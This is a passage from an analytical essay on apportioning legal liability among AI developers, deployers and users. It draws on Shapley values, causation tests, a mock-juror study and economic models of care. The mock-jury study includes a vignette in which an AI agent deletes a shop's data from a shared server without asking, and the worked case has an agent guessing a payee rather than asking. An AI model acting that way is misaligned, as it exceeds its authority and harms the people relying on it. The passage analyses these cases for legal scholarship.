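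Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, instead calculate a Shapley value for every individual piece of data and add up the values for each owner. Treating each group as a single player invites what they call a "shell company attack", in which an owner divides its data among several companies to raise its total. They prove that their method is the only one that satisfies group versions of Shapley's axioms and makes a group's total independent of how everyone else is grouped.

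The equivalent for liability would calculate a share for each careless act. Suppose the developer trained a model that guesses and then skipped the test that would have caught the problem, and both mistakes were necessary for the loss. With the deployer's act and the user's, there are four acts at $30,000 each. The developer's side owes $60,000 whether one company or two made its mistakes, so corporate structure doesn't affect the amount. But a careless act, unlike a piece of data, is not a natural unit. A lawyer could describe the skipped test as three acts by listing the engineer who didn't run it, the manager who didn't ask and the policy that didn't require it.

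For compensation, grouping parties by ownership seems the better fix, because ownership is easier to establish than the number of mistakes. But the user still pays more when the developer and the deployer are the same company.

### Is the AI system a party?

The same arithmetic applies if the agent is counted as a party. We then have to imagine that the agent, still running on the faulty model, had asked the manager which roofers she meant instead of guessing. This is easy to imagine because it guesses only some of the time. The client would then have kept the money, so the agent's guess is a fourth necessary cause and its Shapley share is $30,000. On Chockler and Halpern's measure, the agent scores 1 and nobody else's score changes.

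The argument against counting the agent as a party is that its guess was not a separate contribution. In the causal model, the agent picks the wrong payee whenever the AI model has the fault and the instruction is careless, so the release and the instruction already determine the guess. Listing the agent counts the AI model's fault twice, once as the developer's release and once as the agent's guess. If being a necessary step were enough for a share, the similarity between the two company names would also be assigned $30,000.

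On Porter and colleagues' view, an AI system cannot have duties, so it has no standard of care to fall short of, even if the agent, unlike a company name, made a choice. Calculating the Shapley value requires such a standard to define the baseline of careful conduct. One can compare the agent's conduct with what a good model would have done, but that is a standard for the developer.

A separate entry for the AI makes more sense for errors that would remain even if everyone had been careful. For example, a well-tested model may still occasionally misread an invoice. No one's carelessness caused the resulting loss, so a court would need some other reason to make anyone pay.

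### Who takes over the AI's share

If the agent does get $30,000, somebody else must pay it or the client goes without. The possible results are:

| Who takes the AI's share | Developer | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (the client is $30,000 short) | $30,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| The developer | $60,000 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| The deployer | $30,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 |
| The user | $30,000 | $30,000 | $60,000 |
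| All three, in proportion | $40,000 | $40,000 | $40,000 |

The argument for holding the developer responsible treats the AI as a product. The AI's behaviour comes mostly from training, which the developer controls. A manufacturer can also insure against accidents and spread the cost over its customers. Justice Traynor of the California Supreme Court made this insurance argument for strict product liability in 1944, in a case about Coca-Cola. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, by Tin Trung Nguyen, Jiannan Xu and colleagues, argues that it also applies to most AI companies, although no American state has enacted strict liability for AI products.

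The argument for holding the deployer liable treats the AI as an employee. Employers generally have to pay for wrongs their employees commit at work, a rule called vicarious liability. Under the *Restatement*, the employer takes on the employee's entire share, whether liability is otherwise joint or proportionate. Nguyen and colleagues add that a company should not be able to avoid liability by replacing a clerk with an AI agent and then blaming the agent's autonomy.

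That is a good argument, but in the base case it applies more naturally to the user, because the property firm would otherwise have employed a clerk to pay the roofers. The deployer looks more like a staffing agency that sent the clerk. A court would have to ask who controlled how the agent did its work, and both had some control, since the firm set the task and the deployer decided whether anyone had to confirm the payment.

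The employee analogy also raises the question of when to combine the deployer's share with the agent's. Georgia courts treat an employer and an employee as a single wrongdoer. If a court treated the deployer and the agent that way before applying the Shapley value, they would count as one of three parties and owe $40,000. If it first gave the agent a separate share and then passed that share to the deployer, the deployer would owe $60,000 in total.

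In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a jury put 19% of the fault on an employee and 45% on the employer. A Pennsylvania court then added the two shares, and the total of 64% took the employer over the state's 60% threshold for joint and several liability. A court could do the same with an AI agent's share. Suppose a jury assigned 40% to the developer, 24% to the deployer, 16% to the user and 20% to the agent. Adding the agent's share to the developer's would bring the developer to 60%, over a 51% threshold. If damages were $120,000 and the user were bankrupt, the developer would then owe $91,200, made up of its own $72,000 and the user's $19,200.

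Dividing the AI's share among the other parties in proportion to their own shares is the most neutral option. With those percentages, the developer gets 50%, the deployer 30% and the user 20%, as if the agent had never been counted. American courts often treat a bankrupt defendant's share this way. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman* (1983), a California court reallocated a missing share so that two parties with 10% and 40% of the fault ended up with 20% and 80%. Utah also rescales when legally immune wrongdoers hold less than 40% of the fault in total. Immunity is probably the closest comparison for software, which no court can order to pay.

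However, a bankrupt defendant is usually independent of the others, while an AI system is something that one party built, another configured and a third used. If the guess came from a flaw that the developer knew about, it seems wrong to assign part of the responsibility to the user for the sake of neutrality. In the base case, it is cleaner to leave the agent off the list of parties and let the jury count the guess as part of the developer's fault.

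### Where mock jurors moved the blame

Jurors might not follow this advice, and Nguyen and colleagues tested what they might do instead. They recruited 199 Americans online, all with at least a bachelor's degree, and trained them to judge fault by lack of care, but-for causation and foreseeability. Each participant judged two of four invented cases in which somebody lost $100,000. In one, a scammer used a cloned voice to fake a kidnapping. In another, a man with a kidney condition followed a friend's AI-assisted weight-loss plan. In the third, an AI system leaked an unpublished novel. In the fourth, an agent deleted a shop's data from a shared server.

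The experiment had three phases. Participants first divided the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. They then learned that the AI was not a legal person and could not bear fault, and divided it again among the other three. Finally, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and divided the fault once more while an on-screen calculator showed what each defendant might owe.

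In the first phase, 36% of participants gave the AI some fault in at least one of their two cases. Participants faulted the AI in nearly 40% of responses about the leaked novel and the lost data, where the deployer had also contributed to the harm, but in only 16% of those about the kidnapping and under 10% of those about the diet. Some treated the AI as independent. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting files without asking and thought the company deserved no separate blame. Another gave it 35% but added that it could only do what the deployer's settings allowed. People who thought of their own AI tools as having minds were hardly more likely to blame the AI.

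Nguyen and colleagues used two methods to measure where the AI's fault went. One participant's answers illustrate both. They concern a case in which an editor uploaded the manuscript of a friend's novel to an AI system, the company trained on it by default, and strangers then extracted long passages.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 10% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
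| First benchmark: deployer takes the AI's share | 10% | 55% | 35% | – |
| Second benchmark: everyone's share grows in proportion | 11.8% | 47.1% | 41.2% | – |
| Second answer | 25% | 30% | 45% | – |

The victim's share was 15 points higher than the first benchmark and the user's was 10 points higher. They were about 13 and 4 points higher than the second benchmark, so this participant counts as shifting blame on both measures. Two other participants gave the same first answer. One then chose 12%, 47% and 41%, which counts as a shift only on the first measure. The other chose 10%, 55% and 35%, which doesn't count as a shift on either measure.

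On the first measure, fault moved to the victim or the user in 71 of the 97 responses that had blamed the AI, or 73%. On the second, it did so in 26 of 95, or 27%. (The second measure excludes two responses that had given the AI all the fault.)

The 27% is the more informative figure. The 73% includes people who kept the other parties' relative shares the same, and counting them as shifting blame assumes that the deployer should absorb the AI's share. Even the 27% may be too high, because some people may have changed their minds for other reasons. Every participant learned that the AI could not bear fault, so no comparison group answered again with the AI still on the list.

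The shift can still greatly affect how much an individual victim recovers. If liability is proportionate and the user has no money, the author recovers $30,000 from the deployer under the participant's second answer. The author would have recovered $55,000 if the deployer had taken the AI's share.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) coined the phrase "moral crumple zone" for a related pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash, and in Elish's account the human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, despite having limited control over it. The idea is close to the "liability sink" that Porter and colleagues see in the Uber case. The experiment fits this idea only partly. On the second measure, the user gained in 16 responses, but the victim, who was not operating anything, gained in 13. The users had also made real mistakes, so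 a larger share for them was not necessarily excessive. In the base case, where the client did nothing wrong, the property manager would be most likely to absorb the agent's share.

The participants' percentages were more reliable for ranking the parties than for measuring their shares of fault. Participants had also said whether each party contributed to the harm, should have prevented it and could have prevented it. In the second phase, when these answers made one party look worse than another, that party received at least as much fault 84% of the time, compared with 58% if the shares were shuffled randomly. When two parties had identical answers, their shares were within ten points of each other only 37% of the time, compared with 27% after shuffling. People therefore seem to depart quite often from the equal treatment that the Shapley value requires, although they may have had reasons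 that the questions didn't capture.

In the third phase, Nguyen and colleagues looked at whether people adjust their percentages to get around a liability threshold. Some participants learned a rule with a threshold, such as joint and several liability for a deployer with at least 51% of the fault, while others learned only rules without one. Only 10 of 258 responses under the threshold rules crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the comparison group. None of the four threshold rules had a statistically significant effect alone, but together they made an outcome on the victim's side of the threshold 3.9 percentage points more likely, a statistically significant increase.

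Those who crossed the threshold did not mention the money. One raised the deployer's fault from 10% to 51%, assuming that the company had led the user to believe the manuscript would be safe, which was not in the case description. Another lowered a victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough to preserve the claim, and gave almost the same explanation as before.

Large effects therefore look unlikely overall, but the experiment provides weaker evidence about each rule. For the 51% rule, an effect of up to about 15 percentage points remains plausible. For the rule that bars any victim with any fault, only 23% of the relevant responses started in the range where jurors had the most reason to adjust them.

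Nguyen and colleagues conclude that states could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without encouraging jurors to invent fault. Joint and several liability would protect victims when the AI's share moves to a user who can't pay, but not when it moves only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 responses on the first measure.

In all four cases, one company both developed and deployed the AI, so the experiment doesn't show whether jurors would move an AI's share to the lab that trained the model or to the software company that sold the agent.

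## Which rule leads each party to take care

A rule for dividing a loss also affects how many losses happen. A developer deciding whether to repair a model compares the cost of the repair with what it expects to pay if it does nothing, which depends on the rule. Economists therefore judge liability rules by the precautions they lead parties to take. In their view, the best precautions minimise the total cost of care and harm, whoever bears it.

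### Two stable outcomes under but-for charges

*An Analysis of Causation and the Scope of Liability* (Shavell, 1980) contains the best-known result in favour of charging each party only for the difference it made. It finds that under this rule, everyone taking the best precautions is always a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no party can gain by changing its own conduct while the others keep to theirs. If everyone else is careful, a party that slips is a but-for cause of all the harm that follows and must pay for it. The party therefore prefers to take care as long as care costs less than the harm it prevents.

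This is true even of overdetermined harms. In the failed-flag case, neither company owed anything under the but-for test, but a developer that expected the deployer to pass on its flags would have had good reason to raise them. Many economists concluded that courts didn't need to relax the but-for test for such cases. In 1985, however, Richard Wright concluded that Shavell's theory had failed because courts did impose liability in them.

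Lando and Schweizer found that carelessness can be stable, just as taking care is, which the economists had missed. Their example has two firms polluting a river, but it applies equally well to a developer and a deployer. Suppose each can spend $49,000 on a safeguard. If both do, their client loses nothing. If only one does, the client loses $70,000, and if neither does, $100,000. The total cost is lowest when both take care, at $98,000, compared with $100,000 when neither does and $119,000 when only one does.

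If both are careless, each company's but-for charge is $100,000 − $70,000 = $30,000. Its Shapley share is $50,000. Either company therefore faces these costs:

| The other company is | Cost of taking care | Cost of carelessness, but-for charge | Cost of carelessness, Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | $49,000 | $70,000 | $70,000 |
| Careless | $49,000 | $30,000 | $50,000 |

Under but-for charges, each company does best by matching the other's level of care. Both would prefer that neither take care, which costs each of them $19,000 less than if both did, because the client bears $40,000 of the loss. Under the Shapley value, taking care costs each company less whatever the other does, though only $1,000 less if the other is careless, so mutual carelessness is no longer stable.

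The careless outcome is not certain, because a company that isn't sure what the other will do should skip its safeguard only if it thinks the other is more than 52.5% likely to skip too. Lando and Schweizer don't predict which outcome companies will reach, but they cite a 1990 experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues on games of this kind. Most people in it began with the choice that corresponds to carelessness and moved towards the efficient one only over repeated rounds.

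### Why covering the whole loss is enough

Lando and Schweizer trace the problem to the $40,000 that nobody pays. Under their compensation principle, every stable outcome minimises total costs if careful parties pay nothing and careless parties together always pay at least the harm their carelessness added.

In the example, either company can limit its cost to $49,000 by taking care, so both will stay careless only if neither pays more than that, or at most $98,000 between them. If they have to cover the client's whole $100,000 loss, at least one of them pays more than $49,000 and would rather take care. The same argument works for any number of parties, and Lando and Schweizer extend it to victims who can take precautions themselves.

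A partial converse also holds. If a rule undercompensates the victim after some combination of careless acts, the parties will, at some costs of care, stay careless when they shouldn't. In the example, this happens whenever the safeguard costs each company between $30,000 and $50,000.

The principle supports adding-up, not the Shapley value in particular. Suppose a jury always put 70% of the fault on the developer and 30% on the deployer when both were careless. The developer would owe $70,000 and would take care. The deployer would then also owe $70,000 and would take care too. Joint and several liability also works if both companies can pay. The NESS test works if the victim can collect the full loss from any party that passes it. Lando and Schweizer still prefer the Shapley value to the NESS test, partly because of its axioms.

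Without the condition that careful parties pay nothing, both companies may skip their safeguards. Suppose liability is strict, so that fault doesn't matter, and the two companies split every loss equally. If only one company is careful, the other pays just $35,000 of the $70,000 loss, which is less than the $49,000 that care would cost it. The only stable outcome is then for both to be careless, even though the client always recovers its full loss.

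Companies can also take too much care if being more careful reduces their share of liability. Guttel and Leshem, in *The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers’ Liability*, find that this happens under strict liability when the parties' precautions are complements, each making the other more useful, because the parties compete for a smaller share. When the precautions are substitutes, the parties take too little care. Guttel, Procaccia and Winter, in *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, likewise argue that economists have worried too much about diluted liability and too little about excessive care.

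These results are a concern for the EU's directive on defective products, which does not require fault. A lot will depend on how national courts divide damages. Dividing them by the Shapley value, with careful conduct as the baseline, avoids the problem because a careful party owes nothing.

### Harms that overlap and harms that compound

But-for charges are too low when harms overlap, that is, when one party's carelessness adds less harm if the other has been careless too. In the example, either company's carelessness alone would have caused $40,000 of the same damage, so neither is a but-for cause of that part. The failed flag is the extreme case, where both charges are zero and the companies can remain careless no matter how cheap the safeguards are.

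When harms compound, one party's carelessness makes the other's worse, and the charges add up to at least the whole loss. *Additive and Non-Additive Risk Factors in Multiple Causation* (van Velthoven and van Wijck, 2009) gives the example of an accident that costs $750 and has an 8% chance of happening if one party is active and a 20% chance if both are. If either party stopped, the risk would fall by 12 of the 20 percentage points, so each pays 60% of the damage, or $450. The total is $900, which is $150 more than the damage. The paper suggests that the state could collect such surpluses and use them to compensate victims whose harms overlapped.

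Overlap is less of a problem when failures are rare and independent. Suppose carelessness by either company creates a 1% chance of losing the same $100,000. A developer that is careless alone expects to pay $1,000. If the deployer is careless too, the developer still expects to pay $990, because the two failures rarely coincide. The developer then saves money by being careless only if the safeguard costs more than $990, and a safeguard that expensive is barely worth buying anyway. Lando and Schweizer accept that their result fits recurring or closely correlated harms better than rare accidents. Some AI failures do recur. For example, an alert that a deployer has switched off fails every time, so the developer's failure to raise flags never makes a difference.

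But-for charges can also fall short because one careless act may cancel another. Lando and Schweizer imagine a doctor who prescribes a drug that would kill the patient and a nurse who forgets to give it. The patient survives but gets sicker for lack of treatment. The doctor's mistake made no difference to the outcome and the nurse's prevented something worse, so neither owes anything under a but-for rule. The nurse pays for the setback under the NESS test, but the doctor pays under the Shapley value, which puts the incentive to take care on the person whose mistake was more dangerous.

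American courts have often, but not always, held both parties liable for overlapping harms. In *Saunders System Birmingham Co. v. Adams* (1928), a company leased out a car with defective brakes, and the driver hit a pedestrian without trying to brake. The brakes would presumably have failed if used, but the court did not treat the company as a cause. The developer's defence in the failed-flag case is the same, and Lando and Schweizer think courts should reject it when the other sufficient cause was also negligent.

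### When the developer moves first

Lando and Schweizer assume that the parties choose without seeing each other's choices. In AI supply chains, though, the developer usually releases a model before deployers decide what safeguards to build around it.

But-for charges work even worse in the $49,000 example if the deployer can see what the developer did. If the developer takes care, the deployer will too, because care costs $49,000 and being the only careless party costs $70,000. If the developer is careless, the deployer will be too, because it will then be charged only $30,000. The developer can predict both responses, so it chooses carelessness and pays $30,000 instead of $49,000. Mutual carelessness, previously one of two stable outcomes, is now the outcome to expect from two self-interested companies. Under the Shapley value, the deployer would respond to a careless developer by taking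 care, which would leave the developer with a $70,000 bill, so the developer takes care from the start.

One could also repair the but-for test by asking how the deployer would have responded if the developer had been careful. The deployer would have been careful too, and the client would have lost nothing, so the developer is charged the full $100,000. The legal scholar Dillbary argues similarly that two parties can each be a but-for cause of an overdetermined harm. Lando and Schweizer reply that this fails when the parties act simultaneously, because neither knows what the other is doing, but their objection doesn't apply to a deployer that has already tested the model.

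Another fix is to charge the parties in the order in which they acted. The developer would pay the $70,000 that its carelessness causes by itself and the deployer the $30,000 that it adds, which restores the developer's incentive to take care. But van Velthoven and van Wijck show that this rule works badly when harms compound. Suppose a $100,000 loss happens only if both companies are careless, the developer's repair costs $20,000 and the deployer's safeguard costs $150,000. The developer's carelessness causes nothing by itself, so the developer pays nothing and skips the repair. The deployer must then pay for the whole loss, but that is less than the price of the safeguard, so it skips the safeguard too. The client's $100,000 goes missing, although a $20,000 repair would have saved it.

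Full but-for charges solve that case, because the developer would owe $100,000. But suppose the deployer's safeguard costs only $40,000. The developer can leave the model as it is, knowing that the deployer will now buy the safeguard to avoid a $100,000 bill. No harm occurs, so the developer owes nothing, but the precaution has cost $40,000 instead of $20,000. Van Velthoven and van Wijck find that this is a general risk with compounding harms: whoever acts first can steer the other party towards the outcome that best suits the first mover. Dividing losses differently may not help, because the deployer's safeguard prevents the loss.

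The law could prevent this by making the repair the developer's duty and not requiring the safeguard. The developer would then owe everything if both parties were careless. Lando and Schweizer say that their principle also applies when parties act in turn, if the second party's duty doesn't depend on what the first one did. But it would be strange to excuse a deployer from checking the output when it knows that its model guesses. A more natural solution is for the deployer to demand a lower price for a model that needs $40,000 of protection.

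There is some evidence that people exploit the first move less than this theory predicts. In a laboratory experiment reported in *Several liability with sequential care* (Jacob, Lambert and Peterle, 2022), pairs of participants invested one after the other to reduce the probability of a harm and shared the liability if it happened. First movers invested much more than predicted. Second movers tended to reciprocate, investing more after a generous partner and less after a selfish one, instead of choosing the cheapest option. Making the shares of liability unequal could restore the first mover's incentive to invest.

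In a related experiment on voluntary contributions, by Gächter and co-authors, second movers were willing to punish first movers who contributed too little but unwilling to reward those who contributed. This suggests that the reciprocity is mostly negative, though the threat of punishment may be enough to deter first movers from contributing too little. I am cautious about applying either result to AI companies. A deployer that responds to a careless release by dropping its own safeguards hurts its clients and itself, and a developer with thousands of deployers has less reason to fear any one of them than a participant has to fear their only partner.

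### Parties that cannot pay

The compensation principle assumes that the parties can pay what they owe. Suppose the deployer in the $49,000 example has only $20,000 and never buys its safeguard. The developer's care then prevents only $30,000 of harm, so spending $49,000 on it is wasteful. But-for charges give the developer the right incentive, because it would rather pay $30,000 in damages than $49,000 for care. It would take care if it owed a Shapley share of $50,000, or $80,000 under joint and several liability. The client would still bear $50,000 of the loss, the same as under but-for charges, because a careful developer owes nothing and the deployer can pay only $20,000 of the remaining $70,000.

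This fits another finding by Jacob and colleagues, that the first mover invested too much in avoiding the harm when the second mover could become insolvent. *Efficiency of Liability-Sharing Rules*, by Jacob, Lambert and Garcia, reports a different experiment, in which two firms could reduce the size of a harm. In that experiment, insolvency led to underinvestment, and which of two sharing rules worked better depended on how solvent each firm was.

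Jacob and Lovat (2016), in *Economic Analysis of Liability Apportionment Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, account for the parties' limited funds in the liability rule. They consider a technology supplier and an industrial operator that can cover the damage together but not alone. Suppose the damage is $100,000, the supplier has $80,000 and the operator has $60,000. For the damage to be paid in full, the supplier must pay at least $40,000 and the operator at least $20,000, which leaves $40,000 for the rule to divide between them.

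The best way to divide liability depends on the market. The supplier chooses how reliable to make its technology and sells it to the operator, who then decides how careful to be. A monopolist can charge the operator for everything that a safer product saves the operator in expected damages, and it also saves on its own expected damages. It therefore gains the full benefit of its safety work however the court divides the damages, and the operator should pay as much of them as it can. In the example, the operator would pay $60,000 and the supplier $40,000. A supplier with competitors can't raise its price in this way, so it may need a larger share of the liability to make it invest in safety.

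*Multiple Tortfeasors in High-Risk Activities* (Jacob and Lovat 2026) again proposes a split that depends on the two firms' bargaining power. According to the paper, this would require courts and regulatory agencies to work together, which makes sense because a judge in an accident case rarely knows how much competition the supplier faced. For AI, the rule could also, oddly, raise a developer's liability whenever a rival released a comparable model.

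### Care that nobody else can see

A monopolist is rewarded for safety only if its customers can tell that the product is safer. Hay and Spier showed in 2005 that if users can pay for the harm they cause and can observe how much manufacturers invest in safety, making users alone liable is efficient, because they would pay more for safer products. If users can't pay in full, it may help to make manufacturers cover the shortfall.

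Deployers and users can see much less of what an AI developer does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that full information about companies' risk management is not public. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) studies liability in this situation. Its model has a developer and an operator, a human decision-maker such as a doctor, engineer or lawyer.

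The operator can do something risky, such as build to a new design, or choose a safe option. The AI recommends one or the other. With some probability the AI is reliable and its recommendation is right; otherwise the recommendation is no better than a coin toss. The developer can pay to raise this probability above a publicly known baseline, but nobody else sees whether it has. The operator can pay to check the recommendation. The check sometimes reveals that the AI was unreliable, though it does not reveal the right answer. If the project harms third parties, either the developer or the operator has to compensate them, and the operator's reputation suffers whichever of them pays.

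If the operator is liable, it makes good decisions about when to check the AI's recommendation and when to go ahead. But the developer invests nothing in accuracy, since customers won't pay for accuracy they can't see and the developer doesn't pay for accidents. If the developer is liable, it invests in accuracy, but the operator has less reason to be careful, and an operator with little reputation at stake follows every favourable recommendation without checking it.

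De Chiara and colleagues find that operator liability can produce higher combined profits only when it leads the operator to make checks that are worth their cost. (Because the companies pay for all the harm, these profits also measure the benefit to society.) The values behind one of their graphs show how the answer changes as AI improves. The risky project is worth 4 to the operator, goes wrong 30% of the time without advice, and then causes harm of 20 and reputational damage of 4. A check costs 0.2 and catches 80% of unreliable recommendations. Their formulas give these combined profits:

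| Baseline chance that the AI is reliable | Operator liable | Developer liable |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.12 | 0.99 |
| 65% | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| 80% | 2.04 | 2.19 |

Operator liability is better while the AI is mediocre and human checking matters most. Above about 65%, the developer's extra investment is worth more. For activities safe enough to be worth doing without any advice, developer liability is always better in the model, because the operator behaves the same way under either rule.

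De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the operator checked the output. This rule leads to too much checking. It also stops working once the AI is accurate enough that operators no longer bother to check, because the developer then escapes liability and stops investing in accuracy. Courts would also need proof that the operator checked. They discuss splitting the liability as well. A larger share for the operator improves checking, while a larger share for the developer improves accuracy, so the best split depends on which matters more.

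In some of their results, better human oversight can make the overall outcome worse. If people become better at catching errors, a liable developer may invest less in accuracy because it expects them to prevent more of the accidents it would have to pay for.

The model has no separate deployer, which matters in the base case because, with the confirmation screen switched off, making the manager's firm liable would not have led to any supervision at that step. Operator liability therefore loses its main advantage. The manager could still have typed the account number, but would have had to know that it mattered. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) similarly criticizes current law for exposing the person who approves an agent's last step to liability, but not the designer of the component that caused the error.

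*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), the most recent model of the whole chain, reaches a more relaxed conclusion about who should be liable. In the model, one developer sells access to several competing firms. The developer chooses how much to spend on safety training and negotiates a fee with each firm. The firms then add their own safety training before competing for customers. In the main version, only the firms bear the cost of accidents.

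Competition makes the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits, since a safer product lowers a firm's costs relative to its rivals'. The developer may spend too little, because its fees capture only part of the benefit. Making the developer liable has a limited effect, because the developer and the firms account for the liability when they negotiate fees. Minimum safety standards for either the developer or the firms raise spending on safety, but strict ones could slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

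The two models differ on developer liability largely because they make different assumptions about what customers know. In Tsoy's model, firms see the developer's safety spending before they negotiate the fee, so the fee can reflect it, whereas the operator in De Chiara and colleagues' model can only guess. The second assumption seems closer to the situation of a small software company renting a large developer's model. Tsoy also limits the analysis to lower-impact errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and counts accident costs only to the extent that the firms bear them through lost reputation or penalties. If a client lost $120,000 and had no claim against anyone, that loss would not affect the developer's fees.

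## Whether the shares can be computed for a real AI system

Real accidents do not come with equations. Before anyone can divide a loss, someone has to estimate how much harm there would have been if particular parties had been careful. The methods need different amounts of this information:

| Method | What it needs | Three parties | Ten parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | A causal model of the accident | 1 model | 1 model |
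| Shapley value | The harm for every group of parties | 8 groups | 1,024 groups |
| But-for charge | The harm if one party alone had been careful | 3 estimates | 10 estimates |
| Division by fault | A yes-or-no finding on causation, then a comparison of conduct | 3 findings | 10 findings |

Two of the eight harm values in the base case are easy to determine. The harm is zero if no party is careless and $120,000 if all of them are. The other six values have to be estimated. Computing the degree of blame requires information about each party's beliefs as well as a causal model.

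### How hard the arithmetic is

Even with a complete causal model, Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility can be hard to compute. If every variable has only two values, computing it is at least as hard as solving NP-complete problems, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. If variables can take more values, it is harder still, because a program has to find a change that works however one resets certain other variables. Computing the degree of blame can require many such calculations.

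These worst-case results hardly matter for small models. Six two-valued variables have only 64 combinations, and a laptop can try them all. The results would matter if an expert gave each of an agent's several hundred messages its own variable.

Calculating the Shapley value exactly requires a value for every group of parties, and the number of groups doubles with each new party, passing a billion at thirty. Sampling avoids most of this work by averaging over a random selection of the orders in which parties can be added, instead of all of them. Suppose all thirty parties were necessary for a $120,000 loss, so that each owes $4,000. With 1,000 random orders, the estimate for a given party would fall within about $1,300 of that figure 95% of the time, and the calculation would use at most 30,000 group values. With ten parties, sampling 1,000 orders means looking up 10,000 values when only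 1,024 exist, so calculating the shares exactly takes less work.

The main difficulty in computing the shares is finding out what even one group of parties would have done. The number of groups is rarely the obstacle, because few AI supply chains have more than ten parties.

### When carelessness only changes the odds

In the base case, each group of careless parties either causes the loss or doesn't. More often, carelessness only makes a loss more likely. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* extends the Shapley value to such cases by using the probability of the harm as the harm function.

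Its example has two self-driving cars approaching an icy junction. Neither brakes, so they crash. If they had braked, the first car would still have had a 20% chance of failing to stop and the second a 60% chance. The harm function is:

- v(neither car brakes) = 1
- v(only the first car fails to brake) = 0.6
- v(only the second car fails to brake) = 0.2
- v(both cars brake) = 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12

The first car's share is the average of 0.6 − 0.12 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.64. The second car's is 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88 rather than 1 because the ice would have caused a crash 12% of the time anyway. If the crash cost $120,000, the first car's share would be $76,800 and the second's $28,800, and the victim would bear the remaining $14,400.

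The first car's share is larger because it had the better chance of stopping, so its failure to brake lost a greater chance of avoiding the crash. That makes sense if the difference is just luck with the ice. But if the second car was less likely to stop because its brakes were worn out, the worn brakes would reduce its share, unless the baseline also required good brakes.

The baseline here is stricter than careful conduct because parties outside the group do whatever makes the harm least likely, given what the group does. For example, a deployer could always minimise wrong payments by blocking every payment, which no court would expect it to do.

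The paper proves that the shares add up to the avoidable part of the risk and satisfy two other Shapley axioms, equal treatment and a zero share for a party that never adds harm. However, a party's share can fall when the outcome is described more broadly, even if the broader outcome was avoidable, although the paper claims otherwise. Suppose a faulty model sends money to the wrong company, and the deployer then ignores the bank's warning, so nobody recalls the payment. Both failures were necessary for the client to lose the money permanently, so the developer and the deployer each have a share of 1/2. But the deployer's share of the broader outcome, that money went to the wrong company, is 0. The proof assumes that a larger harm function gives everyone a larger Shapley value, but the Shapley value depends on the differences in harm between groups.

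A computer can calculate these shares in polynomial space. It needs only a modest amount of memory because it handles one group at a time and keeps a running total, but the time can still double with each added party. The paper also shows how to find stable strategies for agents that treat responsibility as a penalty. It reports no experiments, and its method needs a full list of states, actions and probabilities, which nobody has for a language model working in a property firm's accounts.

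### Three simulated crashes

Such a list is easier to write for cars. Niu, Zhang and colleagues (*Who is Responsible?*, 2024) rebuilt three crashes from US traffic-safety data in a driving simulator. They divided the road into car-length cells and gave each vehicle up to four moves: ahead, ahead left, ahead right and stop. At each moment before the crash, their program picks the safest moves for one group of vehicles while the others repeat what they actually did. It then assumes that everyone drives safely from that point on. The program uses the Shapley value to divide the resulting changes in crash risk, then rescales the shares to add up to 1.

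A car that hit a pedestrian got a share of 1, and the car driving beside it got 0. An SUV that left a petrol station and merged into a truck also got 1. In the remaining case, a car making a U-turn collided with a motorcycle, and each got 1/2 because either could have stopped in time. A traffic court would probably hold the turning car more responsible, and Niu and colleagues accept that their measure leaves out the law and ordinary driving conventions.

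The two-vehicle crashes took 1.6 and 3 seconds to analyse, and the three-vehicle U-turn took 88 seconds. Most of the extra work is in simulating the road. Adding a third vehicle only raises the number of groups from four to eight, but three vehicles on an eight-cell road have 512 joint positions and up to 64 joint moves, compared with 81 and 16 for the SUV and the truck.

Niu and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. One ignores vehicles far from the crash, which seems safe. The other drops any vehicle that could not have lowered the risk by changing its own move while the others kept theirs the same. This is a but-for test, so it wrongly drops both vehicles when either one's mistake alone would have been enough to cause the crash.

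### Replaying an agent's task

Nobody can list a language model's possible moves like this, but an investigator can run the agent again. Suppose they rebuild the base case with a fake bank and someone playing the manager. They give the agent the same instruction 100 times with the deployer's confirmation step off and 100 times with it on. The money goes to the wrong company in 62 replays without the step and in 8 with it. Those 8 happen because the manager sometimes confirms without reading.

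difference in harm rate = 0.62 − 0.08 = 0.54

margin of error = 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.08 × 0.92/100) ≈ 0.11

Switching off the step raised the chance of a loss by 54 percentage points, give or take 11. If the deployer is charged this increase multiplied by $120,000, it owes $64,800, with a plausible range from about $52,000 to $78,000. Cutting the margin of error to 3 points would take about 1,300 replays of each version.

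This is the difference in probability that Hu and colleagues use to measure a party's contribution. But the client has already lost the money, so one could instead ask how likely the step would have been to prevent that loss. If the step never causes a wrong payment itself, it would have prevented about 54 of the 62 losses, or 87%. Chockler and Halpern's reasoning about Glenn's cold would then put the charge at about $104,500. The choice between the two questions changes the bill by almost $40,000, and running more replays can't determine which question to use.

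Rare failures are harder to study. If a model picks the wrong payee once in a thousand payments, a set of 100 replays has about a 90% chance of containing no failures. A Shapley calculation for the base case would also require replaying all eight combinations of careful and careless parties, which takes 800 replays at 100 each.

Estimating a harm rate also requires replays that fail about as often as the live system would, though they don't have to reproduce the original run exactly. In *Causal Agent Replay*, Shah (2026) presents an open-source tool for rerunning agents and warns that hosted models can give different outputs even on the setting meant to remove randomness. This happens because rounding varies slightly with the number of requests the server is processing. A model running on one's own computer with a fixed random seed did replay exactly.

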